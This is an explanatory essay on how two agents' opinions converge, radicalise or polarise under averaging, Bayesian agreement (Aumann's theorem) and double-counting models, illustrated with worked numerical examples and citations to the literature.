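# Radicalisation and polarisation between two disagreeing agents who keep updating on each other's opinions

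## Two agents, their opinions and their trust in each other

Opinion dynamics is the study of how opinions change when people hear what others think. The smallest case involves two people. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 70% chance that her town's new bridge will open on schedule, and Ben thinks there is a 30% chance. They tell each other their estimates, each adjusts, and they repeat this for many rounds. Modellers call Ann and Ben agents, a term that also covers simulated people and, more recently, language models.

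The conversation can end in three ways. Ann and Ben may compromise near 50%, become nearly certain on the same side (say, both at 99% or both at 1%), or become nearly certain on opposite sides, with Ann at 99% and Ben at 1%. Simulations of whole populations have the same three outcomes. *The role of network topology on extremism propagation*, which simulates a few extremists with firm opinions mixing with everybody else, calls them central, single extreme and both extreme convergence.

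*Models of Social Influence* (Flache, Mäs and colleagues, 2017) traces the formal study of social influence back to models of the 1950s and 1960s in which each agent moves a constant fraction of the distance towards the other's opinion. Under that rule, a gap between two people can only shrink. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson, who worked on these models, noted that real communities do split into two camps and wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get that result.

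### Opinion, confidence and trust

The word "opinion" has two meanings in this literature. Ann's opinion is the probability she gives to a yes-or-no claim. In other models, an opinion is a position on a numerical scale. *Opinion dynamics*, a review by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025), gives the example of the European Social Survey, which asks people to place themselves between 0 (European unification has already gone too far) and 10 (it should go further). The two meanings are easy to confuse because modellers often represent both as numbers from 0 to 1. But someone who answers 7 out of 10 is not 70% sure of anything, and may be completely sure that 7 is the right position. A probability of 0 or 1 means certainty, whereas a person can hold an extreme position on a scale with plenty of doubt.

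Confidence is how sure an agent is of its own opinion, measured by how far its probability lies from one half. Ann and Ben are equally confident, since each is 20 percentage points from 50%. In the well-known "bounded confidence" models, however, the word means a tolerance, the widest gap in opinion at which an agent still listens. Flache and colleagues illustrate these models with a tolerance of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, so Ann and Ben would ignore each other if they stood at 0.7 and 0.3.

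Trust is the probability an agent gives to the other's statements being right more often than wrong, and a probability below one half is distrust. *Trust in the CODA model* (Martins, 2013) represents this with two types of agent. Ann assumes that Ben is either trustworthy, and picks the right answer with some probability α above one half, or "useless", and does so with some probability μ below one half. (The label is a little misleading, because reliably wrong statements are quite informative, unlike coin flips.) Ann's trust, τ, is the probability she gives to Ben being trustworthy, so she expects his next statement to be right with probability τα + (1 − τ)μ. With α at 75%, μ at 25% and trust at 70%, this is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 60%.

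Other researchers define trust a little differently. The philosopher Erik Olsson treats it as perceived reliability. In *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize* (2020), each agent spreads its belief over every degree of reliability, from systematic falsehood to systematic truth, and for some purposes Olsson summarises this spread by its average. Two agents with the same average can still react differently to the same messages, because one may hold that average far more firmly. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), the listener is unsure whether a reported piece of evidence is real. He works out the opinion he would hold if it were and the opinion he would hold if it were not, and mixes the two according to how likely he thinks each case is. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measured a language model's trust by asking it how likely the other party's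 judgement was to be sound.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Most of the models in which opinions are probabilities use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so Ann's 70% is odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, notes for a course at MIT, state the rule like this:

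posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The prior odds of a claim are its odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are its odds after. The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The evidence supports the claim if the factor is above 1 and counts against it if the factor is below 1.

Now suppose Ben says "no, the bridge will be late", and Ann thinks his statements are right 60% of the time. If the bridge will open on schedule, Ben says "no" by mistake with a probability of 40%. If it will be late, he says "no" with a probability of 60%. The Bayes factor is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, so Ann's odds on the bridge opening on schedule drop from 2.33 to 1.56, which is a probability of 61%.

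Taking the natural logarithm of the odds turns this multiplication into addition. Ann starts with log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, Ben's "no" adds ln(2/3) = −0.41, and she ends at 0.44. Ben starts at −0.85, and a "yes" from an equally reliable Ann would add 0.41. On this scale 50% is zero, 90% is 2.2, 99% is 4.6 and 99.9% is 6.9, while complete certainty is infinitely far away. Log-odds therefore separate opinions that look almost identical as percentages. Martins reports that agents in an earlier version of his model routinely reached probabilities like 1 − 10⁻³⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to 1. The log-odds of that probability are about 691, which a computer can store easily.

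Adding up log-odds is valid only when the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that once the truth of the claim is fixed, one piece does not make another more or less likely. Orloff and Bloom work through a disease that affects 0.5% of people and a test that detects 99% of cases but also gives a false alarm for 2% of the healthy. A positive result multiplies the odds by about 50, which raises the probability of disease from 0.5% to about 20%. Suppose the doctor then reads the same printout again and multiplies by 50 again. She arrives at 92%, although she has learned nothing new about the patient. This mistake is double counting, which means treating a repeated or returned message as new, independent evidence. It is much easier to make in a conversation than with a printout, because Ann often cannot tell whether Ben's second "no" rests on anything that his first did not.

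### Radicalisation, polarisation and group polarisation

An agent radicalises when its opinion moves towards certainty, or towards the end of the scale. Two agents or two camps polarise when they move away from each other, towards opposite extremes. Polarisation in this sense requires both sides to radicalise, but two agents can radicalise without polarising if they move towards the same extreme. Two simple measures show the difference. Starnini and colleagues measure extremeness as the average distance from the neutral point. Olsson measures polarisation by how far opinions typically lie from their average (the root mean square deviation), which runs from 0 when everybody agrees to 0.5 when half are certain the claim is true and half are certain it is false.

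| | Ann | Ben | Extremeness | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Compromise | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Same extreme | 99% | 99% | 0.49 | 0 |
| Opposite extremes | 99% | 1% | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The psychologists' term "group polarisation" is confusing because the members of the group need not move apart. In *Fragmentation and Cybercascades*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes it as the tendency of people who deliberate together to move to a more extreme point in the direction they already leaned. Researchers have found this effect in over a dozen countries. If Ann at 70% talks to Carol at 65% and both finish at 95%, that is group polarisation. It is slightly different if Ann and Ben both finish at 99%, since Ben began on the other side.

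Writers use "polarisation" for all three, often without saying which they mean. Some have introduced other terms to distinguish them. Olsson calls the strengthening of like-minded opinion "escalation" and reserves "polarization" for a divided group. Flache and colleagues call the split into opposed camps "bi-polarization". In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, "belief polarization" means any case in which two agents' opinions move further apart, which would include a pair who drift from 52% and 48% to 55% and 45%. Kopecky (2023), in *Argumentation-induced rational issue polarisation*, separates all of these from affective polarisation, meaning growing animosity between groups. Animosity can rise without any change in what people think about the issue. It also differs from distrust as Martins defines it, since Ann can dislike Ben and still think him a good judge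 of bridges.

Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) list nine senses of "polarisation" in *Understanding Polarization*, and their list is not exhaustive. Some of the distinctions between them disappear when there are only two agents. For instance, the spread (the gap between the highest and lowest opinion) is then always twice the dispersion (the average distance from the mean). But "polarisation" can still mean either a state or a process. Two agents whose opinions move from 95% and 5% to 90% and 10% are depolarising, though they remain highly polarised.

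### The choices every model must make

A model of Ann and Ben has to specify what they send each other. In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982), the agents announce their current probabilities. In Martins's model and in Laputa, the simulation program that Olsson developed with Staffan Angere, they send only a yes or a no. When Ben sends a no, Ann cannot tell whether his probability is 30% or 1%. Kopecky's agents send arguments, each with premises and a conclusion, so the listener can also see the reasons.

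Even a plain number from Ben can make Ann more moderate or more extreme, depending on her updating rule. Suppose Ben had said 60% when Ann was at 70%. She might move towards his number, to 65%, which Starnini and colleagues call assimilation. Or she might reason that Ben also leans towards yes, presumably for reasons of his own, and move further in that direction, which they call directional updating. If she takes his 60% as independent evidence with odds of 3 to 2, her own odds rise from 2.33 to 3.5, which is 78%.

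Whether the agents speak in turn or at once can determine where their opinions end up. Suppose Ann starts at 70% and Ben at 30%, they exchange only "yes" and "no", each takes the other to be right 60% of the time, and both count every statement as fresh evidence. Each "no" lowers Ann's log-odds by 0.41, and each "yes" raises Ben's by 0.41. If they speak at once, they approach each other for two rounds and cross in the third, when Ann reaches 41% and Ben 59%. After that they keep swapping sides forever. If Ben speaks first in each round and Ann adjusts before she replies, she has dropped to 41% by her third reply and says "no". From then on both say "no", each takes the other's "no" as confirmation, and both move towards 0%. If Ann speaks first, both move towards 100%. In bounded confidence models, however, Flache and colleagues report that changing how many agents meet at once alters some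 details but not the main results.

Modellers also have to specify whether agents get new evidence between rounds. Agents in Laputa can consult their own outside source as well as each other. Olsson switches this source off to get what he calls a "closed room", in which any gain in certainty must come from talk. Evidence can also stop arriving because of what the agents believe. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, agents learn about an action by trying it. Once they all wrongly believe it is the worse option, nobody tries it, so they never see the results that would correct them.

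Finally, trust can be fixed or learned. Martins lets his agents learn it, again by Bayes' rule. Ann thinks the bridge will probably open on schedule, so to her a "no" from Ben is probably a mistake, and it lowers both her confidence in the claim and her trust in him. With the numbers used above, both fall from 70% to 61%. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) simulates 50 communicating agents over 50 steps. Agents who updated their trust did better at first, but those with fixed trust caught up, and visibly overtook them where sources were right 66% of the time, because learned trust had made existing divisions more stable.

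Four accounts of what happens to Ann and Ben make these choices differently. On the agreement account, the opinions of two honest reasoners converge if they keep exchanging them. On the double-counting account, they mistake repeated information for new evidence, and each becomes surer than the evidence allows. On the distrust account, each comes to think the other so unreliable that the other's disagreement counts as support. On the distance account, people move away from any opinion that is too far from their own.

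## The view that repeated exchange leads to agreement

Ann and Ben come to agree in two different kinds of model. In averaging models, each moves part of the way towards the other's opinion, for whatever reason. In Bayesian models, each works out what the other must have learned to hold their opinion. Averaging keeps both between their starting opinions, whereas Bayesian reasoners can agree on something more extreme than either began with.

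### Averaging

*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) traces the averaging model to the social psychologist John French, who wanted to measure social power, or how much each person's starting opinion counts in the group's final one. The statistician Morris DeGroot later generalised the model into a procedure for experts with different probability estimates to reach a single estimate.

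Let A be Ann's opinion and B be Ben's. These can be probabilities or positions on a scale, since the arithmetic is the same. Ann puts weight a on Ben's opinion and Ben puts weight b on hers, where both weights lie between 0 and 1:

new A = A + a(B − A)

new B = B + b(A − B)

Subtracting one line from the other gives the new gap:

new A − new B = (1 − a − b)(A − B)

If two agents keep averaging their opinions using fixed weights, the gap between them shrinks by the same factor every round. Suppose Ann starts at 70% and puts a weight of 0.1 on Ben's opinion, while Ben starts at 30% and puts a weight of 0.4 on Ann's. The gap then halves each round. They reach 66% and 46% after one round, 64% and 54% after two, and 63% and 58% after three.

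We can find the opinion they converge on from bA + aB, which never changes because Ann's move and Ben's move alter it by equal and opposite amounts. When both opinions have reached a common value x, this quantity is (a + b)x, so x = (bA + aB)/(a + b), which is 62% here. Ann's starting opinion has a weight of 80% and Ben's has 20%. In French's terms, Ann has four times as much social power as Ben because he listens to her four times as much as she listens to him.

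There are two exceptions. If both weights are 0, nobody moves. If both are 1, Ann and Ben swap opinions every round forever.

Neither agent's opinion can leave the initial range. Ann's new opinion is (1 − a)A + aB, a weighted average of the two old opinions, so it cannot lie above the higher or below the lower of them. The same is true of Ben's, so the range after each round lies inside the range before it. The weights can change between rounds because this argument applies to each round separately. Ann can give Ben's opinion a large weight in one round and none in the next, and she will still never go above 70%.

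Gilardoni and Clayton found in *On Reaching a Consensus* that repeatedly averaging log-odds leads to consensus under essentially the same conditions as averaging probabilities. The opinion agreed on can differ a good deal between the two methods. With equal weights, 99% and 50% average to 74.5% as probabilities and to about 91% as log-odds, but both results lie between the two starting opinions. Ann would end up outside that range only if she added Ben's log-odds to hers, as she did when his 60% moved her from 70% to 78%.

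One reason to assume that people average their opinions is that, in early experiments cited by Proskurnikov and Tempo, the positions of two people moved towards each other as they talked. Another reason is statistical, and applies when the opinion is an estimate of some quantity. *The Role of Mistrust in the Modelling of Opinion Adoption* (2021) extends a model by Martins in which each agent has a best guess and an uncertainty (a standard deviation), and uses Bayes' rule to combine its guess with the other's. If the agents trust each other completely, the result is an average that gives more weight to the more certain agent. For example, if Ann's guess is 7 with an uncertainty of 1 and Ben's is 3 with an uncertainty of 2, Ann's guess gets 80% of the weight and Ben's gets 20%, so both should move straight to 6.2.

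### Stubborn agents and agents who stop listening

Ann and Ben may stay attached to their first opinions. In the 1990s Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added this to the averaging model:

new A = λ[A + a(B − A)] + (1 − λ) × (Ann's first opinion)

λ is Ann's susceptibility to influence. With λ = 1 she is an ordinary averager, and with λ = 0 she never changes her opinion. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) calls 1 − λ stubbornness.

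If Ann and Ben both have a λ of 0.8 and put a weight a = 0.25 on each other's opinions, they move from 70% and 30% to 62% and 38% in the first round. The pull of their initial opinions grows as they move away from them, and they settle near 57% and 43%. The permanent gap between them is (1 − λ)/(1 − λ(1 − 2a)) times the original one, here a third.

If only Ann is attached to her first opinion, both end at exactly that opinion, 70%, however slight her attachment is, as long as Ben gives her some weight. Ben has no attachment to his own first opinion, so he settles only when he agrees with Ann. Once they agree, the only remaining influence on Ann is her first opinion, so she settles there. With λ at 0.95 for Ann, 1 for Ben and the same weights of 0.25, Ann drops to about 53% over five rounds, and then both rise slowly to 70%.

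Experiments with small and medium-sized groups have supported the Friedkin–Johnsen model, according to Proskurnikov and Tempo. Like plain averaging, though, it cannot produce an opinion outside the initial range, because each new opinion is a weighted average of opinions inside that range. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), which uses both models as baselines for groups of language models, describes them as "structurally incapable" of doing so. This makes both models fairly easy to test. If Ann and Ben start at 70% and 30%, and both reliably end at 90%, no choice of weights or stubbornness will fit.

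Bounded confidence models add a cut-off to averaging. Under the pair rule of Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues, as *Opinion Dynamics with Highly Oscillating Opinions* (2025) states it, each agent moves a fraction μ of the way towards the other if the gap is smaller than a tolerance ε, and otherwise stays put. The fraction is at most one half, since at one half both agents jump to the midpoint. With μ = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, Ann and Ben go from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4, then 0.55 and 0.45, and finally meet at 0.5. With ε = 0.3, they stay at 0.7 and 0.3 forever. If a pair shares one tolerance, there is nothing in between, because a gap that starts inside the tolerance only gets smaller and a gap that starts outside it never changes. (In a large population, the same rule can produce several separate clusters.)

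Unequal tolerances favour the less tolerant agent. Suppose Ann listens only to opinions within 0.2 of her own, and Ben to opinions within 0.5 of his. Ben moves alone for three rounds, to 0.4, 0.475 and 0.53. He is then close enough for Ann to listen too, and they meet at about 0.62 instead of 0.5.

The reason people would have such a cut-off is unclear. Flache and colleagues link it to confirmation bias and to social judgement theory, which holds that people reject messages too far from their own position. *The Role of Mistrust in the Modelling of Opinion Adoption* objects that nobody has explained how to measure ε in a real person, and proposes mistrust as a better explanation. Suppose Ann starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that Ben's number is wrong, in which case it could be anything from 0 to 1. The further his number is from hers, the more likely she thinks it is to be wrong.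 If her uncertainty is 0.1 and he is 0.1 away, she is 84% sure that his number is sound and moves about 0.04 towards him. If he is 0.4 away, she is only 11% sure and moves about 0.02.

Under this rule, Ann always gives the other agent's opinion some weight, which is enough for a pair with fixed uncertainties to agree eventually. Similarly, in one of Abelson's models from the 1960s, the strength of influence could depend in almost any way on the two people's opinions, provided that it never fell to zero. He stated that connected groups would still reach consensus. Proskurnikov and Tempo point out that this is false in general, but true if the strength of influence varies continuously with the opinions. Distance can therefore slow agreement enormously, but it prevents agreement only if the influence disappears entirely.

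### Aumann's theorem

Unlike an averager, a Bayesian considers why the other person disagrees. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that two Bayesians must have the same opinion if two conditions hold. The first is a common prior, which means that Ann and Ben would give the claim the same probability if they had the same information. The second is that their current opinions (their "posteriors") are common knowledge, which means that each knows the other's opinion, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

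To prove this, suppose Ann's opinion is 60% and this is common knowledge. Then some public information, known to both agents, guarantees that her opinion is 60% whatever she has privately seen. Her opinion is therefore also 60% on average over everything she might have privately seen, so the probability of the claim given the public information alone is 60%. If Ben's opinion is 40% and this is common knowledge too, the same reasoning gives a probability of 40% given the same public information. With a common prior, that probability can have only one value, so the two opinions cannot both be common knowledge.

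*Aumann's Agreement Revisited* retells Aumann's own example of a coin with unknown bias. Ann and Ben consider every bias equally likely, and each privately sees one toss. Ann sees heads, so her probability that the next toss will be heads is 2/3. Ben sees tails, so his is 1/3. When they announce these probabilities, each can tell what the other saw. Both then know that there was one head and one tail, so both move to 1/2.

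The result looks like a compromise only because of what they happened to see. If Ben had also seen heads, both would have announced 2/3 and then moved up to 3/4, whereas agents who average their opinions would have stayed at 2/3.

### Talking until they agree

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, restate their earlier result about how two people reach the agreement described by Aumann's theorem. Ann announces her probability. Ben discards every possibility in which she would have announced something else, then announces his own updated probability. Ann does the same with his announcement, and they carry on. If the number of possibilities is finite, they must reach the same opinion after finitely many steps, because there are only finitely many possibilities to eliminate. Once neither can learn anything more from the other's announcements, their opinions are common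 knowledge and Aumann's theorem applies.

Two agents who exchange opinions can agree on one far outside the range they started in. Suppose there are seven equally likely states of the world, numbered 1 to 7, and Ann and Ben are judging the claim that the true state is 2 or 3. Ann learns only whether the state is in {1, 2, 3}, and Ben learns only whether it is in {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. Each knows what the other can learn. If the true state is 2, Ann gives the claim probability 2/3 and Ben gives it 2/5. Once they share these probabilities, each can work out what the other learned, so both give the claim probability 1.

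- Ann knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3. The claim is true in two of these, so her probability is 2/3.
- Ben knows that the state is 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. The claim is true in two of these, so his probability is 2/5.
- Ann announces 2/3. If the state were 4 or higher, she would have announced 0, so Ben now knows that it is 1, 2 or 3. He had already ruled out 1, which leaves 2 and 3, and his probability rises to 1.
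- Ben announces 1. He could be certain of the claim only if the state were 2 or 3, so Ann's probability rises to 1 as well.

The two agents began on opposite sides of 50%, and both ended certain of the claim. Neither made a mistake; they became certain because each had ruled out the possibilities that made the other doubt it. An averaging model would have left both between 40% and 67%.

Ann could not have known beforehand that the conversation would raise her opinion. She starts at 2/3 in states 1, 2 and 3. In states 2 and 3 she ends at 1, but in state 1 Ben would have announced 0 and she would have ended there. Her final opinion is therefore 1 two thirds of the time and 0 one third of the time, which averages to her starting opinion of 2/3. The average final opinion equals the starting one for every Bayesian with a correct model of the conversation, which gives a way to check whether an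 increase in certainty is justified. If Ann can predict that talking to Ben will make her more sure, she should already be more sure.

Such agents must also allow for the chance that their evidence overlaps. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever*, the 1982 paper by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, gives an example with a coin that lands on one side 90% of the time, with heads and tails equally likely to be that side. Somebody tosses it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the tosses, picked at random, and neither knows which one the other saw. Both see heads, so both are 90% sure that the coin favours heads. When Abigail announces this, Benjamin would go to 99% if he were certain that she had seen the other toss, and would stay at 90% if he were certain that she had seen the same one. Since either is possible, he goes to about 94%.

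### How long they can disagree

The theorem does not guarantee quick agreement, and the path to it can look irrational. The table below is a smaller version of an example by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis. There are 40 equally likely possibilities. Ann privately learns the row and Ben the column.

| | Ben sees X | Ben sees Y | Ben sees Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann sees 1 | true in 3, false in 1 | none | none |
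| Ann sees 2 | none | true in 3 | false in 1 |
| Ann sees 3 | false in 8 | true in 24 | none |

Suppose Ann sees 1 and Ben sees X. Ann says 75%. She would have said 75% whichever row she saw, so Ben learns nothing, and he says 25% (3 true out of 12). Ann can now tell that he saw X, since otherwise he would have said 100% or 0%. But this does not change her opinion, so she says 75% again. Ben now knows that she did not see 3, because then she would have dropped to 0%. He moves to 75%, and they agree.

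Ann's second "75%" gave Ben information that her first did not, because it came after his reply, although to an onlooker she has only repeated herself and he has given in. Whether a repeated statement counts as new evidence depends on what the speaker has heard in the meantime, and on whether the listener can work that out.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that almost any finite exchange of probabilities could be the start of a rational dialogue. For example, Ann and Ben could both say 25% for many rounds and then switch to 75%. The only restriction is that if either announces 0% or 100%, the other must agree at once. This makes the Bayesian version of the agreement account hard to test from a transcript, because ten rounds of disagreement could still be followed by agreement in the eleventh.

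Agents can also agree before they have shared all their relevant information. In another example from the review, Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and consider the claim that they rolled the same number. Each gives it a probability of 1/6 whatever they rolled, and each knows that the other will too. They therefore learn nothing by announcing their opinions, although they could settle the matter by telling each other their rolls. Such cases are rare, in the sense that if the dice are even slightly biased, with a different probability for every face, each announcement reveals the roll.

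### Abelson's puzzle

Later writers call Abelson's question about divided communities the community cleavage problem, or Abelson's diversity puzzle. Aumann's theorem makes the question harder to answer because it predicts that ideal reasoners will agree too. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson wrote a paper titled "Are Disagreements Honest?" According to Econlib's summary of their theoretical case, differences in information cannot explain why two people knowingly disagree, because a person's opinion is such a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

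The theorem's conditions are demanding, however, and a common prior has to cover much more than the claim itself. *Aumann's Agreement Revisited* borrows an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes in which two television viewers, A and C, are both 90% sure that a drug is safe. A Mr N then announces that it is unsafe. Both viewers think he would certainly say so if it were true. A thinks there is a 1% chance that he would say so even if the drug were safe, and C thinks there is a 99% chance. A's confidence that the drug is safe drops to 8%, while C's stays at 90%. They agreed about the drug, heard the same statement and applied Bayes' rule correctly, but ended up 82 points apart because they had no common prior about Mr N.

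Doubts about each other's reasoning have a similar effect. In another example from *Aumann's Agreement Revisited*, two people privately consult an oracle that is right 99% of the time about a coin toss. One hears heads and the other hears tails. Each thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is irrational and would give the same answer whatever the oracle said. After comparing opinions, each becomes about 93% sure that the other is irrational and remains about 95% sure of being right about the coin.

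Stubbornness and limited tolerance are partial answers to Abelson, since they let a disagreement last. But neither can make it grow, so neither can take Ann and Ben from 70% and 30% to 99% and 1%. Each of the three rival accounts gets further by dropping a different assumption:

- **Double counting** drops the assumption that listeners know how much of a message is new. Benjamin allowed for the possibility that he and Abigail had seen the same toss, and Ben knew exactly what Ann's second "75%" added. On this account, real listeners do not keep track of such things.
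- **Distrust** drops the common prior about reliability. Ann thinks that she is a good judge and Ben is a bad one, and Ben thinks the opposite.
- **Distance** drops the assumption that influence always pulls people together. In the averaging model, this means that Ann's weight on Ben becomes negative when the gap is too large. With a weight of −0.1, hearing Ben's 30% moves her from 70% to 74%, which is already outside the initial range.

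## The view that counting the same information twice inflates confidence

Suppose Ann eats at a new restaurant and posts a poor review. Ben reads it, eats there himself and posts a poor review too, partly because hers influenced him. Ann sees that somebody else disliked the place, becomes more confident and posts another poor review. Ben's review gave her some new information, since he had eaten there, but it also partly reflected her own first review, so she counted her own opinion twice. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy (2013) use an example like this in *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* to explain "data incest", an engineers' term for reusing information without noticing it.

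The same thing can happen whenever two people exchange opinions more than once. After one exchange, Ben's opinion reflects both his evidence and Ann's. If Ann treats it as based only on his evidence, she counts her own evidence again, and she passes the inflated result back to him when she next states her opinion.

### A pair that keeps adding

Let a and b be Ann's and Ben's log-odds. In each round, both of them add a fraction w of the other's log-odds to their own:

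new a = a + wb

new b = b + wa

The weight w represents how much Ann trusts Ben. It is 1 if she takes his log-odds at face value, 0 if she thinks his statements are no better than coin flips, and negative if she distrusts him. An agent who follows this rule becomes surer when she hears her own opinion repeated back, whereas an agent who averages opinions does not change hers.

Suppose Ann and Ben both started at 50% and then saw independent evidence. Ann's evidence moved her to log-odds of +1 (73%), and Ben's moved him to −0.5 (38%). To pool the evidence correctly, they should add the two log-odds once, which gives 0.5 (62%).

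Adding the two update rules shows that the sum a + b grows by a factor of 1 + w each round. Subtracting them shows that the difference a − b shrinks by a factor of 1 − w. With w = 0.5, the sum grows by half each round while the difference halves:

| Round | Ann | Ben | Sum of log-odds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 38% | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 68% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 68% | 59% | 1.13 | 0.38 |
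| 3 | 72% | 68% | 1.69 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 87% | 87% | 3.80 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 99.99995% | 99.99995% | 28.83 | 0.001 |

The first two rounds look like an ordinary compromise. After that, both agents become more confident every round, although neither has learned anything new since the first round. By round ten, each thinks there is less than a one in a million chance of being wrong. Anyone who knew the starting numbers could have predicted this rise in confidence, but a Bayesian who can foresee becoming more confident should be more confident already.

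Ann's extra confidence comes from counting the same evidence repeatedly. After two rounds, her log-odds are (1 + w²) times her starting log-odds plus 2w times Ben's. The w² term is her own evidence, which went to Ben at half weight and came back at half weight. The 2w term is Ben's evidence, which she counted in both rounds. By round five, she has counted each piece of evidence about 3.8 times.

Since only the sum grows, its sign determines which extreme they reach. Ann began surer than Ben, so both end up on her side, whether or not she is right. If they start with equal and opposite opinions, such as 70% and 30%, the sum is zero and both drift to 50%. But if Ann starts at 71% and Ben at 30%, both are at 80% after ten rounds and above 99.9% after fifteen.

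If w is negative, the sum shrinks and the difference grows. With w = −0.5 and the same starting opinions, Ann is at 99.7% and Ben at 0.3% after five rounds. Double counting can therefore radicalise a pair on its own, but it cannot polarise them without some distrust, which the distrust account explains.

### Why anybody would keep adding

The rule above contains two mistakes. Ann fails to notice that Ben's opinion contains her own evidence, and she adds his latest statement to his earlier ones as if each were new evidence. Suppose both agents avoid the second mistake by replacing the other's old statement with the new one, so that each always holds their own evidence plus w times the other's latest log-odds. With the numbers above, they settle at log-odds of 1 (73%) and 0 (50%). If they had exchanged their evidence once, with the same weights, they would have reached 68% and 50%.

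Ann is still too sure because her own evidence comes back to her, but the effect is limited unless w = 1. It multiplies her log-odds by 1/(1 − w²), which is 1.33 when w is 0.5 and 5.3 when w is 0.9. Avoiding the second mistake is therefore enough to keep a pair with moderate trust from approaching certainty, but avoiding only the first is not, because Ann would still add Ben's original evidence again every round.

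Rahimian and Jadbabaie (2016), in *Bayesian Heuristics for Group Decisions*, suggest why people might make both mistakes. Their agents use slow, deliberate thinking to work out the correct Bayesian response to the first round of opinions, then fast, automatic thinking to apply the same formula in every later round. With w = 1, the formula correctly takes Ann and Ben to 62% in the first round. Their log-odds then double each round, taking them to 73%, 88%, 98% and 99.97%.

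Rahimian and Jadbabaie prove that double counting inflates confidence in any group whose members can all reach each other, directly or through others. Unless two options tie exactly, everybody becomes certain of the option that the group's initial evidence favours when better-connected members' evidence gets more weight. An outsider who collected the same evidence privately would still give some probability to the alternatives.

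A simpler explanation is that people forget who told them what. In Sassine, Rahimian and Eckles (2022), *Influence of Repetition through Limited Recall*, a reader of a social media feed counts a message as new unless she remembers hearing from its sender before, and messages from other senders make her more likely to forget. Her log-odds then grow steadily without limit, possibly towards the wrong conclusion, even though the feed contains only a few independent pieces of evidence.

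One experiment estimated how much people overcount repeated opinions by showing them comments on "The Dress", a photograph that looks blue and black to some viewers and white and gold to others. Each feed had 8 or 10 commenters, one of whom could repeat the same comment, and participants earned more for accurate estimates of how many people held each view. When a comment appeared six times, participants overcounted by about one person on average, whereas counting every copy as a separate person would have added five. They overcounted less when they disagreed with the person repeating the comment, and when they knew in advance what the question would be.

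This explanation fits feeds better than conversations. In the model, a reader with only one source always remembers it, so Ann would never mistake Ben's repetition for new information. She could still overlook her own influence on him, since she can remember what he said without knowing why he said it.

### Persuasion bias

*Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) gave this failing its best-known name. People have persuasion bias if they do not allow for possible repetition in the information they receive. In the paper's model, such people converge on a weighted average of their initial beliefs, as in the averaging models, rather than becoming extreme.

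The difference is that DeMarzo and colleagues' agents estimate a number, such as the cost of a bridge, while the agents in the table above give a probability to a yes-or-no claim. Suppose Ann's estimate is 7 and Ben's is 3, each with an uncertainty of 1. Both should move to 5, with an uncertainty of 0.71. If they then exchange estimates again and treat the second exchange as new, they stay at 5, because two reports of 5 average to 5. But if they also keep track of their uncertainty, it falls to 0.5, then 0.35, and reaches 0.18 by the fifth round. Double counting makes them too sure of a moderate estimate, whereas being too sure of a yes-or-no claim means giving it a probability too close to 0 or 1, which is an extreme opinion.

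Persuasion bias also gives well-connected people too much influence, because their information reaches others by more routes. *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, by Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), gives an example of four people who each start with an equally good private estimate. The first speaks to all three others, and the second to only one. If everybody averages what they hear, the first person's estimate gets 38% of the weight in the consensus and the second person's gets 7%, although each should get 25%. If the four sit in a circle and talk only to their neighbours, the repetitions balance out and everybody gets 25%.

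Brandts and colleagues tested this with groups of four who exchanged estimates for sixteen rounds and were paid for accuracy. Estimates in the circle moved towards equal weights, while those in the lopsided network moved towards the predicted weights, matching them closely once the groups had some practice. Another team had found that people's influence depended on how many others they listened to as well as how many listened to them. When Brandts and colleagues reran that team's network, their results again fitted persuasion bias.

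The model has done worse outside the laboratory. It implies that people's opinions on many issues should line up along a single left–right dimension before they agree. *An indirect test of the persuasion bias* (Page, 2020) used a large survey taken just before a French presidential election and found that political opinions were far from one-dimensional. This counts against the model as a description of national politics, but it is weaker evidence on whether two people double count in conversation, because the one-dimensional prediction also depends on who talks to whom and for how long.

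### Sending only the new part

If the problem is that Ben's opinion includes things Ann already knows, he could send her only what she does not know. Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Belief sharing*, with simulated agents searching for an object on a map of connected locations. In one simulation, two agents start with a slight belief that the object is at location 11 or 13. They cannot move to gather evidence, but they keep sending each other their posteriors. Both become steadily more confident that the object is at one of those two locations.

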